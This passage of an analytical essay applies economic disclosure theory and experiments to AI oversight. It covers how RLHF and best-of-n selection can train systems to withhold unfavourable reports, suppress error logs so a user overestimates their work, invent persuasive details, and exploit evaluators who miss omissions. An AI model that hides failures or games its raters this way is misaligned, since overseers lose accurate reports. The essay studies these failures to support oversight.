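The presenter can get the same result by designing a test. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced this idea, which economists call Bayesian persuasion, in a 2011 paper. The presenter chooses a test before it knows the facts and commits to reporting the result, whatever it is. The overseer knows how the test works and draws correct conclusions from the result.

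The main example in "Bayesian Persuasion" is a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who convicts if a defendant is at least 50% likely to be guilty. Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. A perfect investigation would produce 30 convictions. The prosecutor instead chooses an investigation that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A defendant it points to is exactly 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts all 60. She is right in 70 cases out of 100, the same as if she had acquitted everyone.

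A prosecutor who already knows the truth can't copy this with vague statements. If "the defendant may be guilty or innocent" led to a conviction, he would say it about every innocent defendant, not just 30 of them. The judge would then see a 30% chance of guilt and refuse to convict.

That obstacle disappears if the facts vary by degree. In Titova's version, guilt ranges evenly from 0% to 100%, and the judge wants to convict defendants who are at least 70% guilty. The prosecutor proves that a defendant is "at least 40% guilty" whenever this is true. Half the defendants in that range meet the judge's standard, so the judge again convicts 60 out of 100. Titova proves that in any accept-or-refuse decision of this kind, a presenter that can't lie does as well in its best equilibrium as one that chooses the test in advance. Titova and Zhang show that the same is nearly true if there are many possible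 levels of quality and each is unlikely.

Ali and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for presenters who never gain by revealing everything, such as shoppers whom a seller would charge whatever they proved a product was worth to them. Under a few further conditions, almost any outcome that someone could achieve by designing a test is also an equilibrium when disclosure is voluntary.

A developer that designs its own safety test could therefore report every result honestly and still persuade too often. If it set the pass mark at −0.5 in the hospital's case, two thirds of plans would pass, and the head of IT would have no reason to refuse them. Publishing the test and its pass mark in advance prevents the developer from hiding failures, but the developer can still choose a poor pass mark.

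Even a published test may lose its value if the presenter can run another in private. Suppose a decision-maker refuses a migration plan if the chance that it is good is below 1/3, runs a pilot if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and approves the full migration above that. After seeing a published test, she puts the chance at 1/2, so she would run a pilot. But the presenter may be able to run a second test that shows for certain whether the plan is good, and it will share the result only if the plan is good. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that the presenter ran this test, and she sees no result, her estimate falls to 29% and she refuses even the pilot.

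Dai and colleagues call her belief of 1/2 non-credible because the system could gain by revealing more. A published test that raised her estimate to 3/4 would avoid this problem. She would then already approve the full migration, so she would learn nothing from the absence of a second result.

### When the best presenters show less

All these cases assume that favourable evidence improves the overseer's opinion, but showing only modestly favourable evidence can sometimes lower it. A famous surgeon, for example, doesn't hang a first-aid certificate on the wall. Economists call leaving out such evidence countersignalling, and it works only if the overseer has some information of her own.

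Suppose plans are bad, middling or excellent, worth 1, 3 and 5, and only middling and excellent ones can get a basic certificate. The head of IT also asks a colleague, who recommends every excellent plan, 40% of middling plans and no bad ones. In one equilibrium, only middling plans are presented with the certificate. The presenter of an excellent plan leaves it out, because the head of IT will infer that a recommended plan without a certificate is excellent. Without the certificate, she would value a middling plan at 5 if the colleague recommended it and 1 otherwise, which averages 2.6, so its presenter includes the certificate and gets a certain 3.

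The argument also changes when overseers want different things, because leaving out a detail can then win more approval than disclosing it. Suppose half of all hospitals prefer to move their records in one weekend and half prefer to do it gradually. Each hospital values the method it prefers at 10 and the other at 4, and accepts any proposal it expects to be worth at least 6. If a proposal doesn't specify the method and hospitals consider both equally likely, each expects it to be worth 7, so they all accept. If the system named the method, half would refuse.

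When a detail such as the method suits some hospitals and not others, and the system doesn't know which method a hospital prefers, an enthusiastic proposal can leave it out without the omission being evidence that the plan is poor. This is true even if the method is what matters most to that hospital. But if the system knows the hospital's preference, it would mention the method whenever the plan used the preferred one, so the head of IT should again treat its silence as bad news.

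## Do people notice what they have not been told?

An overseer who draws the right conclusion from a missing report can recover much of what the presenter left out. The calculations so far have assumed that the head of IT does this, but experiments with people show that most presenters can expect an overseer to do it only partly.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, ran a game that closely resembles the hospital's test server with its five grades. At a Harvard Business School laboratory, 324 people played 45 rounds each in pairs, for a total of 7,290 pairings. In every round a computer drew a number from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and showed it to one member of each pair, the presenter. He could report the number or skip, but he couldn't lie. The other member then guessed the number. She earned more for a closer guess, and he earned more for a higher one.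 Both knew these rules, so she knew that a blank screen meant he had chosen to skip.

In theory, presenters should report everything except a 1, and guessers should take a blank screen to mean a 1. The presenters behaved differently:

| Number drawn | How often presenters reported it |
|---|---|
| 5 | 95% |
| 4 | 94% |
| 3 | 81% |
| 2 | 44.5% |
| 1 | 11% |

In the two groups that never learned the right answers, guessers who saw a blank screen guessed 2.24 and 2.28 on average, while the hidden numbers averaged 1.73 and 1.80. A guesser who drew no conclusion from the blank screen would have guessed 3, so people made about 60% of the correction they should have.

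A blank screen was strong evidence of a low number. In one of these groups, 84% of blanks hid a 1 or a 2, although those numbers made up only 40% of the draws. But a guesser who followed the theory and always guessed 1 would have been too low by about three quarters of a point on average, partly because presenters withheld many 2s. How sceptical an overseer should be therefore depends on what presenters actually withhold.

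Presenters had good reason to hide a 2, because doing so gained them about a quarter of a point on average. After the last round, Jin and colleagues asked players what the average guess after a blank had been. In the groups without feedback, those who had been presenters answered 2.27 and 2.14, close to the true figures. More than 85% of presenters' decisions were consistent with their own estimates.

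Guessers understood presenters less well. In the same two groups, they thought presenters had reported about 27% of the 2s, when the true figure was about 42%, so they imagined too many 2s behind the blank screens. They also imagined too many 3s. Many players took both roles during the session, and as a group they presented more shrewdly than they guessed. This may be because a presenter has only one number to consider, while a guesser has to imagine what he would have done with each of five numbers.

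Larger rewards didn't clearly help. When Jin and colleagues multiplied the stakes by ten for one further decision, guessers still gave up 9% of their best possible payoff, compared with 10.5% before, a difference that could easily be chance. Guessers also overestimated the hidden numbers when there were ten numbers instead of five. The hidden numbers averaged 2.6 and the guesses 3.4.

### What cured the error

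Another 90 players saw the result of every round: the secret number, whether the presenter had reported it, the guess, and their own payoff. The table compares them with the 120 players who also switched between roles but saw no results.

| Rounds | Average hidden number, no feedback | Average guess, no feedback | Average hidden number, with feedback | Average guess, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
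| 1–15 | 1.88 | 2.46 | 1.90 | 2.19 |
| 16–30 | 1.83 | 2.25 | 1.62 | 1.90 |
| 31–45 | 1.67 | 2.09 | 1.46 | 1.50 |

With feedback, the overestimate had almost vanished by the last 15 rounds, and presenters had begun to report more of their 2s. Without feedback, guesses were still 0.4 too high at the end. Players who got no feedback and kept the same role throughout didn't improve. Their overestimate was 0.5 in the first 15 rounds and 0.6 in the last 15.

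Members of the feedback group learned to correct their guesses after surprisingly few blank screens. Each saw only seven or eight in the whole session, though they also learned from their turns as presenters. The regressions suggest that players responded directly to the feedback, since those who found out they had guessed too high guessed lower at the next blank screen.

Statistics about other people's choices helped much less. After round 45, Jin and colleagues showed players how often presenters in their session had reported and withheld each number, enough to work out the average hidden number exactly. Neither the guesses nor the reporting changed significantly over five more rounds. In an early account of the project for the economics site VoxEU, the three economists had described this kind of summary as effective and more realistic than individual feedback. The revised paper doesn't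 support the claim that it is effective, although five rounds is a short trial.

People may also fail to apply what they learn in one game to another. Jin and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Li and Schipper in which players had trouble applying what they had learned with one range of numbers to a different range.

### Two accounts of the mistake

Economists have two main models of this error. In a *cursed equilibrium*, which Eyster and Rabin proposed in 2005, people know how often others take each action but neglect how those actions depend on what the others know. A fully cursed guesser knows that presenters skip a third of the time but doesn't connect skipping with low numbers, so she guesses 3. In *level-k reasoning*, people think only a few steps ahead. A level-0 presenter reports or skips at random. A level-1 guesser expects such a presenter, so she learns nothing from a blank and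 also guesses 3. A level-2 presenter expects that guess, so he hides his 1s and 2s. A level-3 guesser expects him to hide them, so she guesses 1.5. Each extra step of reasoning brings the players closer to full disclosure.

A belief that was 40% naive and 60% correct would produce the average guess of about 2.25. But when Jin and colleagues estimated each player's naivety separately, most players seemed to be either almost fully naive or almost fully correct. An average of 60% of the correction may therefore not describe any real overseer well. The same omission could mislead one head of IT completely and not mislead her colleague at all.

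### When the gap is easier to see

People might find it unusually hard to notice that information is being withheld when the screen is completely blank. If a presenter reports one number and withholds another, the contrast might prompt people to ask why. Farina and Leccese tested this in *Hiding a Flaw?* (2025) by giving presenters either one secret number or two that they could report separately.

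With two numbers, presenters reported 1s and 2s 33.4% of the time, compared with 16.5% in the other version, because they expected guessers to be more suspicious of a half-empty screen. But guessers were no more suspicious, and in both versions their guesses for an unreported number stayed close to 3, as if nobody had chosen to withhold it.

The guessers got more information only because the presenters overestimated them. An AI system trained on approval would be less likely to make that mistake, because its reward depends on the ratings people actually give.

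Other experiments also find that presenters hold back unfavourable evidence. Farina and Leccese list studies in which presenters could be vague, compete with each other, or make their disclosures complex. A presenter can use complexity to hide something even after an overseer has insisted on seeing it. The head of IT might demand the rehearsal report and receive 300 pages, with the failed conversions on page 212. Jin and colleagues see their own research on complex disclosure as part of the growing evidence that compulsory disclosure may not achieve its purpose.

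The theory does better in some settings. In a 1989 experiment by Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey, buyers bid against each other for assets whose quality the seller could reveal, and both prices and disclosure unraveled as predicted. Later experiments in which the seller might have had no information also broadly matched the theory. Naive readers also can't fully explain missing disclosures. When Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2015) replaced the reader with a computer that followed a fixed rule, some presenters still failed to disclose when the theory predicted they would.

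### Films, restaurants and salad dressing

Sellers outside the laboratory also leave out bad news, though usually more than one reason could explain it. The clearest case of buyers misreading silence comes from film studios, which sometimes release a film "cold", without showing it to critics first. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) found that studios do this with their weaker films and that audiences don't fully infer the lower quality. Screening a film for critics costs little, so saving money is not an obvious explanation.

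Restaurant hygiene grades seem to be a fair test of the theory, because some cities send restaurants a scorecard to display on the door, which makes disclosure easy and verifiable. Yet many restaurants didn't post theirs until the law required it. One possible reason is that naive customers don't take a missing card as a sign of a poor grade. Another is that regular customers may already have a view of the restaurant and learn little from the card. Bederson and colleagues (2018) also report evidence of countersignalling, in which some good restaurants choose not to display a modest credential.

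Universities often publicise only the rankings in which they did well, as Luca and Smith (2015) documented for business schools. This is like showing only the best of ten rehearsals, and it is most effective on applicants who don't know how many rankings exist.

Before nutrition labels became compulsory in the United States, many foods carried none. Mathios (2000) studied the effect of the change on salad dressing. Omitting the label may have helped sellers because shoppers did not suspect a high fat content. But sellers could have had other reasons to omit it, since labels cost money to produce and shoppers who choose dressing by taste have no reason to avoid a bottle without one. Sellers may also avoid measuring a quality so that nobody can ask for the figure later, or not disclose risks for fear of lawsuits.

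The field evidence therefore shows that voluntary disclosure is often incomplete, but outside the cinema it is a weaker guide to what buyers believe. It also offers some support for the role of experience. Farina and Leccese cite a study of American streetcar companies in the 1890s (Bourveau, Breuer and Stoumbos, 2020), which found that disclosure increased as people learned.

### Can an AI reader spot an omission?

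The head of IT might give the four pages to a second AI model and ask whether to approve the plan. That model would need to notice that something was missing and then draw the right conclusion from it. The laboratory players only had to draw the conclusion, because a blank screen made the omission obvious.

*AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether language models could detect omitted information. The models performed poorly even though the task was simple, and they did worse when less was missing. They did substantially better when the researchers put a placeholder wherever they had removed something. The researchers propose that attention, the mechanism by which a model relates the parts of its input to one another, has nothing to act on where there is a gap.

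AI systems that check medical notes have the same weakness. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), AI judges looked for errors in AI-written clinical notes, and a panel then checked their findings. The panel upheld 32.2% of the reported wrong doses and 24.6% of the reported fabrications, but only 6.1% of the reported omissions. Placeholders would not help here, because putting one in the right spot requires already knowing what the note lacks. An automatic search for better instructions produced a list of items for the judge to look for one by one. With a list like that, a judge would catch a missing rehearsal report, but would catch the old-format records only if the list's writer had thought of them.

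### What AI readers conclude from silence

Nobody appears to have tested language models on the plain version of Jin and colleagues' game, in which the presenter always knows the answer, always wants a higher estimate, and is not charged for disclosing it. The nearest equivalent is a game in *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026). One model knows 12 or 24 facts about, say, a used car or a job applicant, and writes a description. A second model checks a few of the claims and then estimates all the facts, including any the description left out. Half of the facts can be checked, and the first model is penalized if it is caught lying about those.

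Mahmud and colleagues measured how pessimistic the readers were about omitted facts. They added up how far each estimate fell below the average value for that fact, weighting the facts by importance so that the weights for all the facts sum to 1. In the 12-fact games, the five models' totals ranged from 0.03 to 0.10. In the 24-fact games, presenters left out far more, yet the totals for Kimi-K2-Thinking, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini lay between −0.02 and 0. On average, those three models assumed that omitted facts had about average values.

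This doesn't prove the readers were wrong. The presenter paid for every claim it made, so it sometimes had an innocent reason to leave a fact out. For some facts, it also gained from an accurate estimate rather than a high one.

In a more worrying variation on the game, Mahmud and colleagues paired one presenter, Grok 4.1 Fast, with one reader, GPT-5 mini, and changed how much the reader could verify. When the reader could see whether each stated fact was true, the presenter largely stopped inventing things and left out unfavourable facts instead. When the reader could verify nothing, the presenter lied freely. The reader was more pessimistic about omissions when it could verify nothing. In theory, it should be more pessimistic about them when it can verify every stated fact, because silence is most revealing when the presenter can't lie.

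An AI reader can also detect an omission and adjust its judgement in the wrong direction. Mahmud and colleagues give the example of an insurance claim that leaves out the patient's risk factors. The screening model associates the omission with a more serious complaint, and so judges the claim too favourably.

A cleaner test would compare cases where the presenter chose to withhold information with cases where a coin toss determined that it was withheld. A model that accounted for selective disclosure would lower its estimate only when the presenter made the choice.

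### Suspicion in the wrong place

Research on a related skill suggests that models can take a speaker's motives into account but do so unevenly. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined how models treat claims from people who gain by making them. In short scenarios that stated the speaker's reward, the judgements of models without extended reasoning correlated at more than 0.78 with those of a rational listener. For 300 real sponsorship messages from YouTube videos, the correlation fell below 0.2. It improved considerably when instructions drew attention to the speaker's intentions and incentives. The models are now old, and the study concerned claims that speakers made, not facts they left out. But a four-page migration plan is more like the YouTube messages than the short scenarios.

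Models may also fill gaps based on their existing opinion of the source. In *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026), AI shopping agents choosing between two products from different sources picked the one from the favoured source 69% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. Adding the same acceptable price to both descriptions reduced this share in all five models, by 3 to 28 percentage points. So part of the preference seems to have come from the agents' assumptions about what the descriptions didn't mention. An AI reader with a high opinion of the system that wrote the hospital's plan might assume that the rehearsal the plan doesn't mention went well.

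Newer models can be very suspicious without being any better protected. In *Four Bridges* (2026), one agent knew which room was deadly and three others did not. When the informed agent gave honest warnings, 84% of the uninformed agents on Claude Opus 5 expressed scepticism, as did 65% of those on GPT-5.6 Sol. Across all the models, sceptical agents entered the deadly room 44% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. Such sceptical agents discount true statements, whereas under disclosure theory they need only be suspicious of what is left out.

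*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, Princeton, 2026) shows how much a one-sided selection of evidence could affect a verdict. Language models received the evidence from historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, in three instalments. Large models changed their beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule requires, except that the order of the evidence affected their verdicts. GPT-5 convicted in 87% of cases after a first instalment containing the most incriminating evidence, and in 22% after one containing the least incriminating evidence. A real prosecutor might present only the first instalment, but the models eventually saw everything, so the study did not test whether they would take account of evidence being withheld.

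### AI presenters and their readers' mistakes

The presenters in Jin and colleagues' experiment profited because they predicted the guessers' error. AI presenters can acquire the same advantage through training. Cheng and colleagues also trained three small models to act as the prosecution. Some practised only against readers that followed Bayes' rule, and others against readers with a variety of biases. The varied practice increased the average change in readers' beliefs by 2.5% to 12%. Sample arguments suggest that it taught the models to stress causal links, answer objections in advance and handle weak evidence more carefully.

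Models can also exploit private information without any such training. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), AI agents bargained over a sale in which one or both sides lacked some information. Another model scored the informed agents' honesty from 0 to 4, and the averages were all below 2, the lowest being 0.9. The uninformed agents' credulity averaged between 1.7 and 2.6 on a similar scale. All five models tested were more credulous as uninformed sellers than as uninformed buyers, so a model that bargains well in one role may be easier to fool in the other.

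### Who gets the feedback that worked?

The laboratory remedy was unusual in that players learned the number behind every blank screen. Most overseers learn at best how an accepted plan turned out, which is less reliable evidence of whether anything was withheld. If the hospital's migration succeeds, the head of IT may never discover that the system left out a bad rehearsal report.

Programmers who review AI-written code are in a better position to learn to notice omissions. They can run the tests that the system didn't mention, see the results within minutes, and repeat this many times a week. But they learn from this only if they run those tests on code that already looks fine.

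Failing to notice omissions may matter most among the people whose ratings train AI systems. They can judge hundreds of answers without ever discovering what one of them left out. Suppose they behave like the guessers without feedback and give 2.25 to any migration plan that comes without a report. A system then gains 1.25 points by leaving out a report with a grade of 1 and 0.25 points by leaving out a 2, but it still scores higher by attaching a 3, 4 or 5. Training would therefore teach it to withhold reports with the two lowest grades.

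The missing feedback is easier to provide for an AI reader. A developer can generate thousands of proposals, record what each one omits, and correct the reader after every judgement. It is unknown whether skill at spotting omissions in practice proposals would carry over to a real hospital's records, and Li and Schipper's players had trouble applying theirs to a different set of numbers.

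## What happens when training picks the option that looks best?

Training favours responses that raters score highly, including those with omissions the raters overlook. A system may also draft many proposals and send only the one with the highest score. In both cases, the head of IT sees a proposal that was selected for looking good. The strength of this selection, called selection pressure, rises with the number of drafts the system compares or with how strongly training favours high scores.

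### The best-looking of a thousand plans

Suppose the AI system drafts 1,000 migration plans. A reward model, a program trained to predict the head of IT's ratings, scores each plan, and the system sends her the highest-scoring one. A plan's score is its attractiveness A, which equals its quality Q plus an error E. Quality and error are independent, and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of zero. One unit is one standard deviation of quality, so a plan with a quality of 1 is better than about 84% of plans.

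A plan that scores 4 might have a quality of 4 and no error, or a quality of 0 and an error of 4. Both are unlikely, because the probability of a value x in a normal distribution falls in proportion to e^(−x²/2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation. A fairly good plan with a fairly large error is a more likely explanation. The most likely combination is the one that makes Q²/σ_Q² + (A − Q)²/σ_E² as small as possible, which gives

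Q = A × σ_Q² / (σ_Q² + σ_E²)

For normal distributions, this is also the average quality of all the plans with that score. The head of IT should therefore multiply the score by quality's share of the total variance. That share is a half if quality and error vary equally, and a tenth if the error's standard deviation is three times that of quality, because its variance is then nine times as large.

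The highest of 1,000 normally distributed values is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. If quality and scoring error are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, the scores have a standard deviation of 1.41. The option with the highest score then looks 4.6 units better than the average option, but on average it is only 2.3 units better.

| Plans drafted | Winner's score, equal variances | Winner's quality, equal variances | Winner's score, error spread three times as large | Winner's quality, error spread three times as large |
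|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 10.3 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 15.4 | 1.5 |

Decision analysts call the gap between the winner's score and its quality the optimizer's curse, a name James Smith and Robert Winkler gave it in 2006. The scores are right on average across all 1,000 plans, but a plan is more likely to win if its error is large and positive. Choosing the winner is still worthwhile here because, with equal variances, a quality of 2.3 is better than about 99% of plans, and drafting more plans keeps improving the result.

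An overseer who knows the two variances can avoid disappointment by using the formula to shrink the score. She doesn't need to know how many plans the system drafted. Each plan has its own quality and error, so she learns nothing more about the winner from the losing plans. She would need to know the number of tests if the system had tested one plan repeatedly and shown her the best result.

Shrinking can also change which plan she should choose. Suppose a conventional plan scores 2 and an unusual one scores 3, but the reward model is much less reliable on unusual plans. If its error has a standard deviation of 0.5 for the conventional plan and 3 for the unusual one, she should expect the conventional plan's quality to be 1.6 and the unusual plan's to be 0.3. Choosing the highest raw score favours the kinds of plan that the reward model judges least accurately.

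Selection also makes attractiveness less useful for comparing the proposals she receives. Among unselected plans with equal variances, the correlation between attractiveness and quality is 0.71. If every proposal she sees is the most attractive of 1,000 drafts, their attractiveness scores are all similarly high, and the correlation falls to about 0.33.

The idealised form of RLHF described in the first section multiplies each response's probability by e^(βr). This has much the same effect as drafting many plans and choosing the most attractive one. If the reward r is the attractiveness score and the variances are equal, training raises average attractiveness by 2β and average quality by β. A β of 2.3 matches the average result of choosing the most attractive of 1,000 plans.

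### When a few errors are enormous

These results depend on large errors being very rare. Suppose instead that the chance of an error above x is 1/x³ once x is large. One plan in 1,000 then has an error above 10, whereas a quality above 10 practically never occurs. The winner among 1,000 plans typically scores more than 10, but its quality averages about 0.3. Among a million plans, the winner typically scores more than 100 and its quality averages about 0.03. A plan with an error of 100 will win whether its quality is 1 or −1, so quality has less effect on which plan wins as the number of plans grows.

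*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this result. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential function. Suppose error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail. As the required score rises, the average quality of the options that reach it falls back to the average of all options, so in the limit selection does no better on average than picking at random. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper bound, average quality grows without bound.

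The paper's title refers to Goodhart's law, which the paper quotes as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The effect is mild in the normal model, where the score exaggerates the winner's quality but still leads to a better plan. With heavy-tailed error, the score eventually becomes useless as a target.

Developers usually try to limit such problems by penalizing the model for departing from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions. Choosing the best of 1,000 responses, for example, gives a divergence of 5.9. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail when errors have heavy tails. With the 1/x³ tail, about one response in a billion has an error above 1,000. If training made such responses 1% of the total, the average reward would rise by at least 10 and the divergence would be only about 0.15,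 but the other 99% of responses would be no better than before. With normal errors, the same change would require a divergence of about 2,500. The proof shows that such a model is possible, but training may not find it.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two fairly small open reward models. One model's scores for 16,000 chatbot responses followed a roughly normal distribution. The researchers then searched for texts with extreme rewards. A chatbot that used the best of these texts 1% of the time would raise its average reward by only 0.026, at a divergence of about 13. This suggests that the models' errors were light-tailed too, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts.

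### When the error is not random

Light tails don't guarantee a good outcome, because error may depend on quality. In a variation on an example from Kwa and colleagues, the reward model makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 on plans within one unit of average quality and scores all other plans exactly. A plan that scores 4 or more is hundreds of times more likely to be an ordinary plan with a large error than an exceptional one. However high a score the head of IT requires, the plans that reach it have an average quality of at most about 1.

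Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found in 2023 that response quality began to fall when they optimised against small reward models for long enough. Light-tailed error that is independent of quality can't cause this. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depended on quality, because the features that earned undeserved reward also made the responses worse.

A presenter can create this dependence by choosing where to put its effort. Suppose the system has ten hours to spend on a plan and its write-up. An hour on the plan raises its quality and attractiveness by 1 each. An hour on the write-up raises attractiveness by 2 and leaves quality unchanged. Training on attractiveness would teach the system to spend all ten hours on the write-up, which raises attractiveness by 20 and doesn't improve quality. If the head of IT applied the equal-variance formula, she would expect a quality of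 10.

The tenth hour of editing the write-up probably adds less than the first, so the system would divide its time between the write-up and the plan. It would still stop improving the plan as soon as an hour spent on the write-up would gain more approval. Random error makes a high score less reliable, but error that the system can produce on purpose also takes effort away from improving the plan. The head of IT can't use the spread of past errors to correct for deliberate error, because training will have changed how the system earns its scores.

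### When the overseer sees only the log

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses errors that arise because the overseer sees only part of what the system did. In the paper's model, the overseer forms a belief about the rest and rates the system by the average value of what might have happened. RLHF then trains the system to raise her estimate, which may differ from the real value.

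In the simplest example, an AI assistant has installed a graphics driver on a user's computer, which is worth 1 point. It can stop there or try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs run calculations on the graphics chip. A successful installation adds 10 points and a failed one subtracts 5. The user sees only a log. The log always shows a success, but the assistant can hide a failure by suppressing error messages. The user dislikes having failures hidden, so a hidden failure subtracts 1 point more than a visible one.

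Suppose the installation works half the time. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the user thinks it equally likely that the assistant hid a failure or never tried. The total would be −5 in the first case and 1 in the second, so she values such a log at the average, −2.

| What the assistant does | Real value on average | Value as the user estimates it |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1 | −2 |
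| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and suppresses errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

The user rates a visible failure −4 and a silent log −2, so training teaches the assistant to suppress errors. She already suspects that some silent logs hide failures, but training would favor honest logging only if she thought more than five out of six did. Once the assistant has learned to suppress errors, every silent log hides a failure. A user who knew this would rate a silent log −5, and training on her ratings would restore honest logging.

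Lang and colleagues call this failure *deceptive inflation*. The system looks better to the overseer than the truly best policy would, and she overestimates it more. A system can meet this definition without intending to deceive. In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Lang's co-author Emmons gave Filan the example of a child who has to clean the house and sweeps the dirt under the couch.

Greater suspicion can cause a different failure. Suppose the CUDA installation works only 10% of the time, and the user thinks 90% of silent logs hide a failure. Stopping is now the best choice, with a real value of 1, but it leaves a silent log, which the user values at −4.4. She correctly values trying with visible errors at −2.5. The assistant therefore makes an attempt that will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding anything.

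This is *overjustification*, in which the system gets the overseer to underestimate it less, but does the real task less well as a result. In Emmons's version, the child carries the broom through the living room so his parents will see him working, which takes longer and interrupts their television. An AI system might spend most of a migration weekend producing evidence of progress for the head of IT.

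No level of suspicion would lead to the right choice when success is this unlikely. Trying with errors suppressed always looks better than stopping, because it sometimes visibly succeeds and otherwise leaves the same error-free log that stopping would.

If a given situation always looks the same to the overseer, at least one of these failures must occur whenever the policy that looks best differs from the policy that is best. The gap between a policy's apparent and real value equals the overseer's average overestimate minus their average underestimate. Moving from the best policy to the best-looking one raises the apparent value and lowers the real value, so the gap grows. The average overestimate must therefore rise, which is deceptive inflation, or the average underestimate must fall, which is overjustification.

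Filan compared overjustification to costly signalling. Emmons pointed out that they differ because in overjustification the overseer bears the loss and the system gets the benefit. Filan also noted that an overseer worried about what her AI might be doing wrong could welcome some overjustification, because it keeps her informed.

Lang and colleagues tested a training method that accounts for what the overseer can't see. It found the best policy in three of four simple simulated cases, though the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck. The method failed in the first CUDA example because a successful installation looks the same to the user whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so her ratings can't show which she would prefer.

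### Did RLHF make human evaluators worse?

In 2024, Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF would produce errors that people miss. They used two models with seven billion parameters each, which was small even then. One answered questions about long stories by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it, and the other wrote computer programs. For each task, people judged the model's output on 250 questions, both before and after RLHF. The 35 readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the story, while the 10 programmers had ten minutes and could run the code.

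| Task and source of the training reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preferences of chatbot users | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Stories, ratings of arguments on this kind of task | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

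An error rate of 58.5% is worse than tossing a coin. The evaluators didn't put in less effort after RLHF. The readers still used their full three minutes, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests.

The story model invented evidence both before and after training, but after training its inventions were more convincing and it contradicted itself less often. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests. Its wrong programs could pass all of those tests, even when they failed more of the benchmark's tests than the original model's programs did. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on correctness itself, its wrong answers misled people far less often.

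Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the story experiment. The training code cut the stories so short that in about 86% to 88% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the right answer. The reward model was never given the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right with no way to check whether it was. In terms of the selection model, quality accounted for almost none of the variance in the reward.

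Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two story experiments with the full text, a newer model and several smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. When they went back to the shortened stories but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model. The programming experiment had a milder version of the same fault, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short.

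The original authors replied that limited information is part of realistic human evaluation. That is true of the head of IT, who can't compare the four pages with the whole database. But a model that never sees the information it needs can improve only its presentation, and few developers would train one that way on purpose. The story results are therefore good evidence of what happens when the reward can't detect correctness, but only weak evidence of how often normal training causes it. The repeat experiment suggests that when the reward has access to the facts, being right can become the easier way to win approval.

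### Training models to win customers and votes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models of about eight billion parameters to compete for an audience. The models wrote sales pitches from real product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o-mini played 20 readers with different personalities, who chose between pairs of messages. The researchers then trained each model on its winning messages, and in one version also on the readers' comments. The prompts included instructions to stay truthful.

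After training with comments, the models improved modestly, winning between 50.5% and 57.5% of contests against their original versions, depending on the model and the task. The table shows how often a separate model, GPT-4o, detected problems in the messages before and after this training.

| Problem | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9%, 1.3% | 2.3%, 2.6% |
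| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7%, 7.2% | 5.1%, 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7%, 29.9% | 23.0%, 25.0% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7%, 4.8% | 7.8%, 5.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6%, 1.9% | 1.0%, 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, but most of the changes are small. Llama's misleading sales pitches increased by only about three across the 1,024 products in the test set, which could easily be chance. Disinformation in Qwen's posts nearly tripled, which is much harder to attribute to chance. The exception was Llama's posts, which became more accurate as they became more popular, so a model can get better at winning without becoming more misleading.

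The sales task nearly isolates the effect of presentation, because the products were fixed and the model could win more often only by describing them differently. One trained model said a watch case was made of soft, flexible silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. Such inventions may not explain all of the gain, since a clearer description can also help an honest seller.

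El and Zou also showed pairs of Llama's sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. Training against simulated customers can therefore produce pitches that appeal to real ones, and a developer could run millions of these simulated contests without human judges.

### Which mistakes survive review?

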